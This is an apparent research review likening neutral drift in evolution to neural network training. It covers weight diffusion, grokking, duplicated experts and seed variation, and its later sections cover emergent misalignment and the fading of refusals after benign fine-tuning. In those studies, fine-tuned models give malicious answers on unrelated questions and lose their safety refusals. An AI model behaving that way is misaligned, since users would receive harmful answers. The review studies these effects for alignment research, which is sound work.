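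Earlier measurements of c disagree, partly because they cover different stages of training. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) contrasts a 2017 study by Hu and colleagues, which found ordinary diffusion, with one by Elad Hoffer and colleagues, which found that distance grew with the logarithm of time. Under logarithmic growth, each tenfold increase in steps adds the same distance. Hoffer's group measured distance from the untrained weights, when the loss still had far to fall. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) reports that distance grows faster than in ordinary diffusion early in training and more slowly later. According to *Comparing Dynamics* (2018), diffusion largely explains late training, but its strength changes as the weights change.

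All these studies measured distance in weight space. This is a poor measure of new behaviour, because a network can move far along a symmetry direction without changing its outputs.

### Representations that rotate

*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) gives the clearest case of undirected movement. In neuroscience, representational drift means that brain cells slowly change how they respond to a stimulus while the animal's performance stays the same. Pashakhanloo studied the same effect in four kinds of small artificial network that had already reached their best performance and kept learning from a stream of new examples.

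One of the four was a linear autoencoder, a network that passes n input numbers through p hidden units and tries to reproduce the input. If p is smaller than n, the best solution keeps the p directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the other n − p. Rotating the hidden units' activations leaves the output unchanged as long as the output weights reverse the rotation. These rotations are among the few symmetry directions along which noise-induced bias can leave the weights free to move.

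The noise comes from the part of each input that the network ignores. Because the network cannot reproduce this part, most examples leave an error, and learning from that error pushes the weights slightly off the low-loss set. The gradient's component along the set is zero on the set and grows in proportion to the distance from it. The typical squared distance is proportional to the learning rate, η. The squared length of a step along the set is proportional to η² times the square of this gradient component, so the diffusion rate is proportional to η³.

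Suppose that each retained direction has a variance of 1 and each ignored direction a much smaller variance λ. Pashakhanloo's formula for the rate at which a representation rotates is then approximately

η³λ²(p − 1)(n − p) / 32.

For 50 inputs, 10 hidden units, λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the drift rate is about one in nine million per step. After nine million steps, the average similarity between a stimulus's present and original representations would fall from 1 to about 0.37. Doubling the learning rate makes the drift eight times as fast, and doubling the variance of the ignored inputs makes it four times as fast. The analysis assumes that any noise-induced bias has already taken full effect, which takes only about 10,000 steps at this learning rate.

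Adding hidden units changes the last two factors in the formula in opposite directions, because the representation has more room to rotate but the network ignores less of the input. Pashakhanloo tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after reducing each image to its 20 main components. As the number of hidden units increased, drift sped up, then slowed, and stopped at 20 units, when the network ignored none of the input. The measured rates agreed closely with the theory. In another test, which used full images and two hidden units, the network's arrangement of the digits rotated noticeably between steps 16,000 and 100,000.

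Adding independent random noise to every weight, which is more like mutation, had a different effect. In a one-layer network, when this noise was strong, drift increased steadily with the number of output units, because the noise moves the weights directly along the low-loss set and does not depend on ignored inputs.

The output stayed the same throughout. In the linear autoencoder, a rotation does not affect what the network learns next with plain SGD, because the gradients rotate with the weights. The experiment therefore shows that weights can drift without direction for a very long time, but this drift brings the network no closer to new behaviour.

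### Grokking

Behaviour does change in grokking, where a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues named the effect in 2022 after training a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The network soon fitted its training sums but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, until long afterwards it abruptly began to answer nearly all of those correctly too.

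The change inside the network is more gradual. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) reviews earlier findings that networks trained on addition come to represent numbers as points on a circle, which lets them add numbers they have never seen together. The circle forms slowly after the network has memorised the training sums.

Musat uses a model with two weights and one training example, 1 + 1 = 2, to show what can drive the change. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits the example. In training, the weights start at (−1, 1) and quickly reach about (0, 2), where the model gives 10 for 3 + 5. They then move slowly along the line to about (1, 1), where the model can add any two numbers.

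As in the simplest model of dogs and snow, the loss gradient cannot change the difference between the two weights. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the difference, multiplying it by 1 − 2ηλ at each step. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the difference halves about every 350 steps. Weight decay also pulls the sum of the weights below 2, to 4/(2 + λ), which is 1.99 for λ = 0.01 and 1.82 for λ = 0.2. With weaker decay, the model therefore fits the training example better but takes longer to reach the general rule, as Musat observed.

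Musat proved a similar result for larger networks with smooth units. Close to the set of weights with zero loss, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to the set, so weight decay alone moves the weights along it. If the learning rate and weight decay are both very small, the weights move along the set in the direction that reduces the sum of their squares fastest. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, independently proved that training splits into a fast phase that fits the data and a slow phase that lasts for a time proportional to 1/λ. Neither proof needs gradient noise. Musat also trained small networks on modular addition and found that their weight changes matched the predicted direction most closely during grokking.

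Weight decay leads to smaller weights, which may not give the right rule. The example 1 + 1 = 2 also fits the rule "double the first number", with weights (2, 0), and weight decay would move the model away from that rule even if it were the intended one. In the model of dogs and snow, where *a* + *b* = 1, weight decay on *a* and *b* leads to *a* = *b* = ½, so a fox in snow scores one half.

Researchers disagree about whether grokking requires weight decay. Boursier and colleagues cite several examples of grokking without weight decay in classification, although it then tends to happen later and less sharply. The usual classification loss can keep falling slightly as the weights grow, even after the network gets every training example right, so some slope remains. Boursier and colleagues know of no example without weight decay in regression, where a network predicts numbers. *Grokking as Structural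 Inference* (2026) attributes all reorganisation after memorisation to the biases of the optimiser, with weight decay as the main force.

Grokking is still the strongest evidence that a network can change its behaviour greatly while its training loss hardly changes. But the evidence suggests that the weights' movement is directed. If weight decay counts as part of the loss, the weights are moving slowly downhill.

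### Hidden progress

A network can also still be descending the training loss while the loss curve looks flat. Boursier and colleagues mention a delay similar to grokking that Boaz Barak and colleagues found in 2022 when networks learned parities. Barak's group called the improvement before the loss visibly falls "hidden progress". In a parity task, every input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the correct output is the product of a few of them. The network has to learn which ones.

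Suppose the list has 101 numbers and the answer is the product of two of them. A ReLU unit with equal weights on all 101 inputs can reduce the average squared error only from 1 to about 0.99997. But if the unit's output weight is very small, the loss's slope with respect to the weight on each of the two relevant inputs is 99 times as steep as for any other input, and has the opposite sign. This difference stands out from the gradient noise after several thousand examples, so training can strengthen the two relevant connections while the loss still looks flat. When the product involves more numbers, the useful slopes are smaller and the flat stretch lasts longer.

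The resulting loss curve, with a long plateau and a sudden drop, looks much like the fitness of a population that drifts until it finds an exit from a plateau. Repeating the run without batch noise would help distinguish gradient-driven learning from random drift. Full-batch descent from the same weights could still learn the parity, but it would not reach an exit that requires random movement.

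## Experiments with copied and redundant parts of networks

Developers often enlarge a trained network by copying some of its parts, much as gene duplication enlarges a genome. Copying adds spare capacity, and researchers can track the copies from the moment of duplication. The copies could split the original's function between them, as duplicate genes do in subfunctionalization, but only if something first makes them differ.

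### Why identical copies stay identical

Exact copies of a unit receive the same update from every batch, so gradient noise cannot separate them.

Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, built an image classifier in which all the units of a layer started out identical, and trained it to sort small photographs into ten classes. When they made every calculation exactly repeatable, the network reached 24.8 per cent accuracy. Graphics processors normally add numbers in a varying order, which causes tiny differences in rounding. When they allowed these differences, accuracy rose to 95.4 per cent, the same as with random starting weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, worked equally well at a rate of 1 per cent.

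Rounding errors are far too small to specialise the units by themselves, so the slope of the loss must have amplified them. In some runs that relied on rounding alone, accuracy stayed at 10 per cent, the level of guessing, for an unpredictable number of passes through the data before learning began. This resembles a random wait for an exit from a flat region, followed by descent. However, the network was untrained, and varied units could still lower its loss a great deal, unlike in a network whose loss has already levelled off.

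### Wider and deeper networks

Net2Net, a standard method of widening a network, copies units and splits each unit's outgoing weights equally among its copies. Researchers usually add a little random noise to make the copies differ, as *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) explains. *LEMON* (2023) instead splits the outgoing weights unequally, for example into 0.7 and 0.3, so the copies' incoming weights receive different gradients. This amounts to starting away from the midpoint of the line of critical points that duplicating a unit creates.

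Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, used copying to double the width of some internal layers in language models halfway through a training run of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The copies stayed locked together if they inherited the running averages of past gradients that AdamW keeps, or if the researchers reset these averages for all the weights. Resetting the averages only for the new copies separated them, and temporarily raising the copies' learning rate helped further.

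The narrow model ended with a loss of 2.367, and a wide model trained from the start reached 2.310. Plain copying reached 2.328, about 69 per cent of that improvement, and the full method reached 2.315, about 90 per cent. Identical copies can compute only what the narrow model can, so even the plain copies had probably diverged somewhat. The full method used 20 per cent less computation than training the wide model from the start, and its average score on practical tests was slightly higher.

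When whole layers are copied and stacked, the copies do not stay identical, because layers at different depths receive different inputs and gradients. *UpLoop* (2026) therefore copies both the weights and the running averages, then trains each layer independently. In the image transformers of *Growing to See* (2026), many copied layers still had very similar weights after 50,000 steps but much less similar weights after 500,000. Some patterns of computation persisted even as the weights diverged. Similarly, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that language models grown by duplicating layers tend to repeat similar computations at successive depths.

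Stacking can also save computation. In the scaling experiments for *InfiX-V1* (2026), a language model grown in stages to 209 billion weights, training with a single round of stacking took about 20 per cent less computation than training from scratch to reach the same loss.

### One block copied into many experts

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which several parallel blocks, called experts, replace a single block, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. In *Sparse Upcycling* (2022), Aran Komatsuzaki and colleagues showed how to make one from an ordinary, "dense" model by copying a trained block into every expert and adding a new router. The experts start identical but diverge because the router sends them different tokens.

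How far the copies diverge depends greatly on the training. Researchers often measure this by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. In *DeRS*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined a model that answers questions about images and has four experts per layer. After fine-tuning, the experts' similarity to one another and to the original block was still above 0.999. At that level, two experts whose weight vectors are equally long differ by less than 5 per cent of that length.

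The researchers then replaced the separate experts with one shared block and a small correction for each expert. This cut the number of added weights from 2.5 billion to 1.1 million, but the average score was 61.1, compared with 60.8 for full copies. What the experts had learned separately could evidently be stored in very few weights.

A higher learning rate separates copies further from the original. In *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, He, Khattar and colleagues (2024) trained an upcycled model on about 100 billion tokens. When they kept the low learning rate from the end of the original training, the experts' similarity to the original block stayed close to 1. When they raised the rate five- or tenfold at the start, similarity fell to between 0.6 and 0.7, and the model eventually reached a lower loss. These figures compare the experts with the original block,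 not with one another. The experts' similarity to one another would be about 0.65², or 0.42, if they moved away from the block in unrelated directions, but it could still be near 1 if they all moved together.

Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Upcycling*, compared several ways of making the experts differ from the start. Their own method gives half of each expert's internal units new random weights, choosing a different half for each expert. They trained models with eight experts on 500 billion tokens and averaged the scores on 12 tests:

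| Experts at the start | Eight experts, from a dense model of 152 million weights | Eight experts, from a dense model of 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with the whole model trained from scratch | 16.6 | 34.5 |
| Plain copies | 17.9 | 37.4 |
| Copies with noise added to half the weights | 18.6 | 39.1 |
| Copies with half the units replaced | 19.7 | 40.3 |

The upcycled models had the advantage of a dense model already trained on a trillion tokens, so the table does not compare equal amounts of computation. But all three kinds of copies came from the same dense model, and those that differed more at the start did better. Replacing all the units was worse than replacing half, because it discarded too much of what the dense model had learned.

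In the model trained from scratch and the one with half the units replaced, some experts mainly handled Japanese, English or computer code. When the experts were plain copies and the load was balanced only across the model as a whole, the router used two experts for nearly everything and rarely used most of the others. This resembles the way a duplicate gene usually loses its function, except that an expert that receives no tokens gets no gradient from the language-modelling loss and so largely keeps its original abilities.

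Developers in 2026 still treat weak specialisation as a problem. *Marco-MoE* (2026) gives it as a reason to avoid plain copying. The 120-billion-weight model in *Reversible Foundations* (2026) has 460 experts made from 20, with half of each copy's internal positions replaced at random. Its developers recommend routing that protects near-duplicates until they specialise. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) notes that sharing tokens evenly among experts does not stop them from learning the same thing, and adds a penalty when two experts respond similarly to the same token.

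### Do upcycled models keep up?

Upcycled models start with a lower loss than models trained from scratch, but they often improve more slowly. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, fitted the loss with the formula

L = A·D₁^(−α₁)·D₂^(−α₂ + α₃·log D₁) + E.

Here D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the dense model, D₂ the number used after upcycling, and the other symbols are positive constants. More dense training lowers the loss at the start but also slows later progress, through the term α₃·log D₁. For a dense model of a billion weights, the estimated break-even point is about 4 billion tokens, where a model trained from scratch on 4 billion tokens would match one trained on 4 billion before upcycling and 4 billion after.

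*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a larger experiment that started from a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens. A mixture of experts trained from scratch caught up with one upcycled from the dense model after about 500 billion tokens and was ahead after about 600 billion. Olmo-core's developers therefore train their mixture of experts from scratch. The crossover point varies between experiments. In the work by Nakamura and colleagues, the plain copies still scored higher than the model trained from scratch after 500 billion tokens. The models with half the units replaced improved about as fast as those trained from scratch and never lost their lead.

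Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a well-trained block are already close to a good solution, which makes it harder for them to diversify and lower the loss further. If so, divergence between copies is least useful in networks whose performance has already levelled off, which are the networks most like a population on a neutral network. This fits copies being driven apart by the loss better than copies drifting apart, since drift would not need room for improvement.

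### Redundancy without deliberate copying

Ordinary training can also produce redundancy. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information from one position in the text to another. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the heads that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to supply the right name in sentences about two people. When they disabled the main heads, backup heads took over, and the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one shrank by only about 5 per cent.

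Dropout could explain such backups, since it trains a network to work with parts missing. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that other layers compensated when an attention layer was removed, even in language models trained without dropout. It also found that some late layers normally reduce the score of the most likely next token. If removing an earlier layer lowers that score, these late layers may reduce it less, which would look like repair even though no backup had taken over.

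Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a transformer's internal signals to a standard size. Suppose the final signal has a component of 3 towards the right answer, 1 of which comes from a particular head, and a component of 4 in an unrelated direction. Its length is 5, so rescaling gives the right answer a score of 3/5, or 0.6. Without the head, the component towards the answer is 2 and the length is about 4.47, which gives a score of about 0.45. If the signal were still divided by 5, the score would be 0.4, so rescaling makes up for about a quarter of the head's contribution.

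*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this effect offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers. The estimate is rough because it counts negative values as zero and values above 100 per cent as 100. In one small model, the researchers removed a head from the last attention layer, where only rescaling could compensate, and still saw some repair.

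Self-repair could mask damage to a head, much as the protein CYT-18 masks damage to an intron. If the masking were nearly complete, further training could weaken the head with almost no increase in loss until the network depended on the head's backup. To test this, researchers would have to continue training at constant loss and measure whether more heads became indispensable. The removal experiments show only that a network has some spare capacity at the time of the test.

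### A test for subfunctionalization

A small model shows why a neutral division of labour may be harder for networks than for genes. Suppose two copies share two tasks. Copy 1 contributes p₁ to the first task and q₁ to the second, and copy 2 contributes p₂ and q₂. The loss is at its minimum whenever p₁ + p₂ = 1 and q₁ + q₂ = 1. Each copy starts with half of each task. The loss would be the same if copy 1 did all of the first task and copy 2 did all of the second.

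SGD does not move the model there, because every batch changes p₁ and p₂ by equal amounts, and likewise q₁ and q₂. Weight decay and dropout both pull the contributions back towards ½, dropout because a task that depends on one copy fails completely when that copy is off. Independent noise on each weight would let the contributions drift, but they could drift back just as easily, whereas a gene copy that has lost a regulatory region rarely regains it. If each contribution were a product of several weights, stochastic collapse could make the loss of a contribution similarly lasting, because a product near zero tends to stay there.

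The specialised experts in real models probably diverged mainly because divergence lowered the loss. Their abilities may still have declined in ways that did not affect the loss. If an expert never receives Japanese text, training does not test its Japanese, and changes that improve its English may damage its Japanese without raising the loss. That damage would be a by-product of gradient descent on other tokens, so it would not be evidence of drift.

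A convincing test would start from a network in which adding a second copy of some block could not lower the loss. Researchers would duplicate the block, add slightly different noise to each copy, and continue training on the same data. If neutral subfunctionalization occurred, the loss would stay level while each copy became worse than the original at different parts of the work and better at none. At first, either copy could do all the work if its output were doubled, but later the network would need both. The original block could still replace either copy, as the reconstructed ancestor of two proton-pump proteins could replace each of its descendants. A control run from the same starting weights, but without gradient noise, would show whether the slope of the loss had made the copies diverge.

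No published experiment appears to have tested whether copied parts of a network gain new abilities or only lose old ones. *Fate of Duplicated Neural Structures* (2020) discusses whether duplicated neurons might diverge as duplicated genes do, but only as a thought experiment. Upcycled models would make part of the test easy, because the dense model contains the exact block from which every expert was copied. Researchers could replace an expert that handles Japanese with the original block and measure the loss on Japanese text. A higher loss would mean that the expert had become better at Japanese after it was copied, whereas an unchanged loss would suggest that it had at most lost other abilities.

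## Distribution shift and fine-tuning: experiments that expose latent dispositions

Two trained networks can differ in ways that the usual tests miss, much as organisms can carry cryptic variation. To look for such differences, researchers can train the same network several times with different random seeds and test each result on unfamiliar inputs. The seed fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its examples.

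### Equal scores, different behaviour

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs used the same pretrained weights and the same examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which classifies each sentence pair. On new examples similar to the training examples, all 100 models were between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent correct. On pairs in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

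According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models that did well on such pairs and those that failed match the separate clusters that Juneja and colleagues found. The two groups therefore probably separated while the loss was still falling, rather than by drifting apart within a shared flat region of low loss.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training is underspecified if the data and the usual tests cannot determine which of many equally good models will result.

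Pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, also leaves differences between seeds. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled 50 pretraining runs of small models and found that most developed in similar ways, with a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of some of these models word by word. Between steps 256 and 2,000, runs with different seeds became much less alike, although all of them were improving. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, whereas free drift would have moved them further apart. Predictions of rare words, however, ended further apart than they had been at the start, so differences last longest where the data provide the least information.

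Seeds also affect more complex behaviour. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that the fine-tuning seed moderately changed how strongly models showed human-like cognitive biases, but apparently not the underlying pattern. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that the harmful requests a safety-trained model refuses depend more on the particular pretraining run than on the pretraining data. They also found that even reruns from the same seed differ almost as much as runs from new seeds.

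### A hidden difference that fine-tuning brings out

The closest match to cryptic variation comes from Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models were not given the cities' coordinates and had to infer the map from the statements. They differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data, and their final losses were within 5 per cent of one another.

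The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In the fine-tuning examples, either all four cities were in the Americas or none was. The main test mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, and accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Only 15 models reached 30 per cent. Two of these were among the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, about as many as expected by chance. For most models, a new fine-tuning seed made much less difference than a new pretraining seed.

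The good and poor models differed in how they represented the cities internally. Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy a good model's internal representation, and their accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 27 and 28 per cent. When they were trained to copy the good model's outputs instead, accuracy stayed at about 7 per cent. Copying internal representations also worked in two small language models trained on ordinary text.

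The internal map existed before fine-tuning and had little effect on pretraining loss, so it meets the main criteria for cryptic variation. It was not perfectly neutral, since pretraining loss explained 17 per cent of the variation in the results. Similarly, related laboratory enzymes that do one job equally well respond very differently to selection for another. But the experiment does not show that drift produced the different maps, because the runs had different starting weights and could have formed their maps early, while the loss was falling steeply.

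### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of its examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the group called emergent misalignment. This differs from the loss of refusals that even harmless fine-tuning can cause, because the model gives malicious answers to ordinary questions.

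*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the original results, in which the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 chosen in advance. In the main control, the same flawed code appeared as material for a security course and the effect largely disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

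*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Incorrect advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. The result was similar in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the effect does not depend on safety training.

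Smaller models show it too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice and measured how often they gave coherent but misaligned answers to eight open questions:

| Model | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
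| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

After fine-tuning on good advice from the same fields, no model exceeded 0.5 per cent.

Insecure code has a less reliable effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both fine-tuning seeds. Three others did so with one seed. In Nadaf's runs with a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, even the original control failed, because the security-course version of the code produced at least as many misaligned answers as the plain version.

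The format of the data explains part of the gap between advice and code. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote the same content as advice or as code, and the code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. Apparent recovery can also depend on the data. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with about 200 harmless examples, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces the very fast recovery in its own experiments largely to differences in answer length.

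### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn only to give such advice, or it could become misaligned more broadly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, which found that the broad solution is easier to reach and more stable.

A small calculation shows how fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's answers on others. Suppose that fine-tuning has to raise a model's score for bad medical advice by 1. The model already has a general signal for a bad adviser, with strength 3, and a signal specific to bad medical advice, with strength 1. If *a* and *b* are the weights on the two signals, every setting with 3*a* + *b* = 1 solves the task. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes *a* three times as fast as *b* and stops at *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. The general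 signal then supplies nine tenths of the change, and it has the same effect on questions about other subjects. The solution that uses only the medical signal, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, is about three times as far from the starting point.

Zhang and colleagues looked for alternatives to the broad solution by fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. An alternative would be a run that fitted the bad advice at least as well as another but behaved better on other questions. The differences they found shrank as they added test questions, and no clear alternative remained. This suggests that the broad solution is hard to avoid by accident, though all the runs started from the same weights and may have ended at the same minimum.

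Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every few steps and found that, on average, a model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. This resembles a change of behaviour on a flat stretch of the loss. However, Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually kept increasing as the training loss fell, so descent was probably still responsible. Schreiber and Goldstein's runs also lasted only 43 steps, much too few for undirected wandering to move the weights far, so if wandering contributed to the disposition, it did so before fine-tuning.

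### Exposed or newly learned?

Emergent misalignment counts as the release of a cryptic disposition only if that disposition existed before fine-tuning and did not affect the earlier loss.

Much of the evidence for a latent disposition towards misalignment comes from the models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed pretraining text. They found a feature that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Vetter and colleagues strengthened one feature in a Gemma 3 model without harmful fine-tuning and got misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features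 had almost no effect.

Nadaf found a similar structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave a model the same text twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences lay in largely the same directions across four unrelated subjects. When he removed these shared directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model's activity produced misalignment without any training. Removing them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention did not separate the broad disposition from the narrow task.

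Small adapters provide less direct evidence. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights that developers add to a model whose other weights stay fixed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that even a single rank-1 adapter can produce emergent misalignment. A rank-1 adapter measures how strongly the input points in one direction and adds a proportional amount of a second direction to the output. For a 5,120-by-5,120 weight matrix, it has 10,240 adjustable numbers, compared with about 26 million in the full matrix. So few numbers could hardly encode a malicious character on their own, so the rest of the model must supply most of it. But a rank-1 change can still be large, so its simplicity does not prove that the original weights were close to misalignment.

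Prompting is a better test than fine-tuning of whether a disposition was already latent, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Schreiber and Goldstein mention an experiment in which harmful medical or security examples in the prompt produced broad misalignment at rates of 2 to 17 per cent. Examples of insecure code had no such effect.

Li and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning simply switches on a persona. In 12 combinations of model and training data, they measured the distance between each test question and the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. Answers to more distant questions tended to be less misaligned, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that were only prompted to act maliciously showed no such trend. The internal changes caused by fine-tuning also varied with the data. In one model, the changes from bad medical advice had a similarity of 0.77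 to those from bad financial advice, but about zero to those from insecure code.

The two accounts are compatible if the original model could already write as a malicious character and fine-tuning taught it when to do so. In that case, fine-tuning exposed an existing ability, but the tendency to use it in ordinary conversation was mostly learned. In biological terms, the original model was more like a genotype at an exit from a neutral network, which still needs a mutation to change its phenotype, than like a fly with hidden variants.

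The ability probably fails the second criterion, that it made no difference to the earlier loss. Pretraining text contains many malicious characters, and a model that can imitate them predicts that text better. Gradient descent would therefore favour the ability, much as selection favoured the worm variant with a hidden effect on the vulva.

Nadaf also tested whether the directions in weight space associated with the persona were flat, by measuring how fast a loss based on the model's behaviour rose along them. The loss rose with the square of the distance, as at an ordinary minimum, and the total curvature was about seven times that of random directions, so weights would not drift freely along the persona directions. This counts against a flat path to the persona, but the measurement comes from one model after instruction training and does not use the original pretraining loss.

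### Pretraining text or undirected wandering?

To find where the persona features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Many were about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on them did, at rates of up to 10 per cent. Pretraining may therefore have created the characters, while fine-tuning needed conversational examples to connect them to the assistant. The search cannot establish this, because it used a substitute for the models' pretraining data, and the team could not afford to add or remove documents during pretraining.

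Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did change the pretraining data. They trained four models of 6.9 billion weights and asked each what an AI assistant would do when a harmful choice offered an advantage. The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time. The rate was 31 per cent after the researchers removed most text about AI, 51 per cent when they added stories of badly behaved AI, and 9 per cent when they added stories of well-behaved AI. Much of the difference between the ordinary model and the one given good examples remained after both received the same further training. This is strong evidence that pretraining text can create dispositions. But all four models still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, and the filter had not removed stories about human villains, so the experiment does not show where the tendency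 to become misaligned in this way comes from.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks, which allow more control. It trained small models on two variants of each task, one of which stood for misalignment. A larger share of this variant in pretraining made the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread more widely on a hard task, but hardly changed the spread on an easy one. The lowest share was 32.5 per cent, so the experiment did not test whether the disposition would arise without any such data.

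The pretraining explanation also accounts for the similar features in models from different developers, since those models all learned from large amounts of web text. Independent wandering should produce more variety, unless nearly all low-loss settings share the disposition. But training data cannot explain everything, since the city models had the same data and still developed different maps. Wandering might affect details such as how easily a little fine-tuning connects a malicious character to the assistant, if those details don't affect the pretraining loss.

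To decide between the two readings, researchers would have to vary the pretraining text and the movement along flat loss directions separately. They could pretrain some models on ordinary text and others on text without malicious characters, human or artificial, until the loss levelled off. They would then make several copies of each model and train them further at constant loss, each on different batches. Control copies would use batches so large that almost no gradient noise remained. At intervals, the researchers would fine-tune every copy on the same bad advice, with good advice as a control.

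If the training text is responsible, models that never saw malicious characters should resist the bad advice, and copies of any one model should keep responding alike. If wandering is responsible, copies of the same model should respond more differently the longer they train, except in the low-noise controls.

Large language models are poor subjects for this experiment because their pretraining usually stops while the loss is still falling. The city models would also need much less compute. Yang and Park compared finished runs, and 216 of their 278 models generalised no better than a low baseline. Researchers could take one of those 216, continue training copies of it at constant loss with the data in different orders, and see whether any copy develops a map that lets it learn the new task properly.

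## Safety behaviour under training aimed at something else

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Later fine-tuning on a harmless task usually includes no such requests, so its loss does not measure whether the model still refuses them. Refusals often fade during this fine-tuning. The evidence points to the slope of the new task's loss as the main cause, although refusals could also fade if the weights drifted freely in directions that don't change that loss.

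### How often refusals weaken

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave the first clear report that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken safety behaviour. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, and then sent them harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

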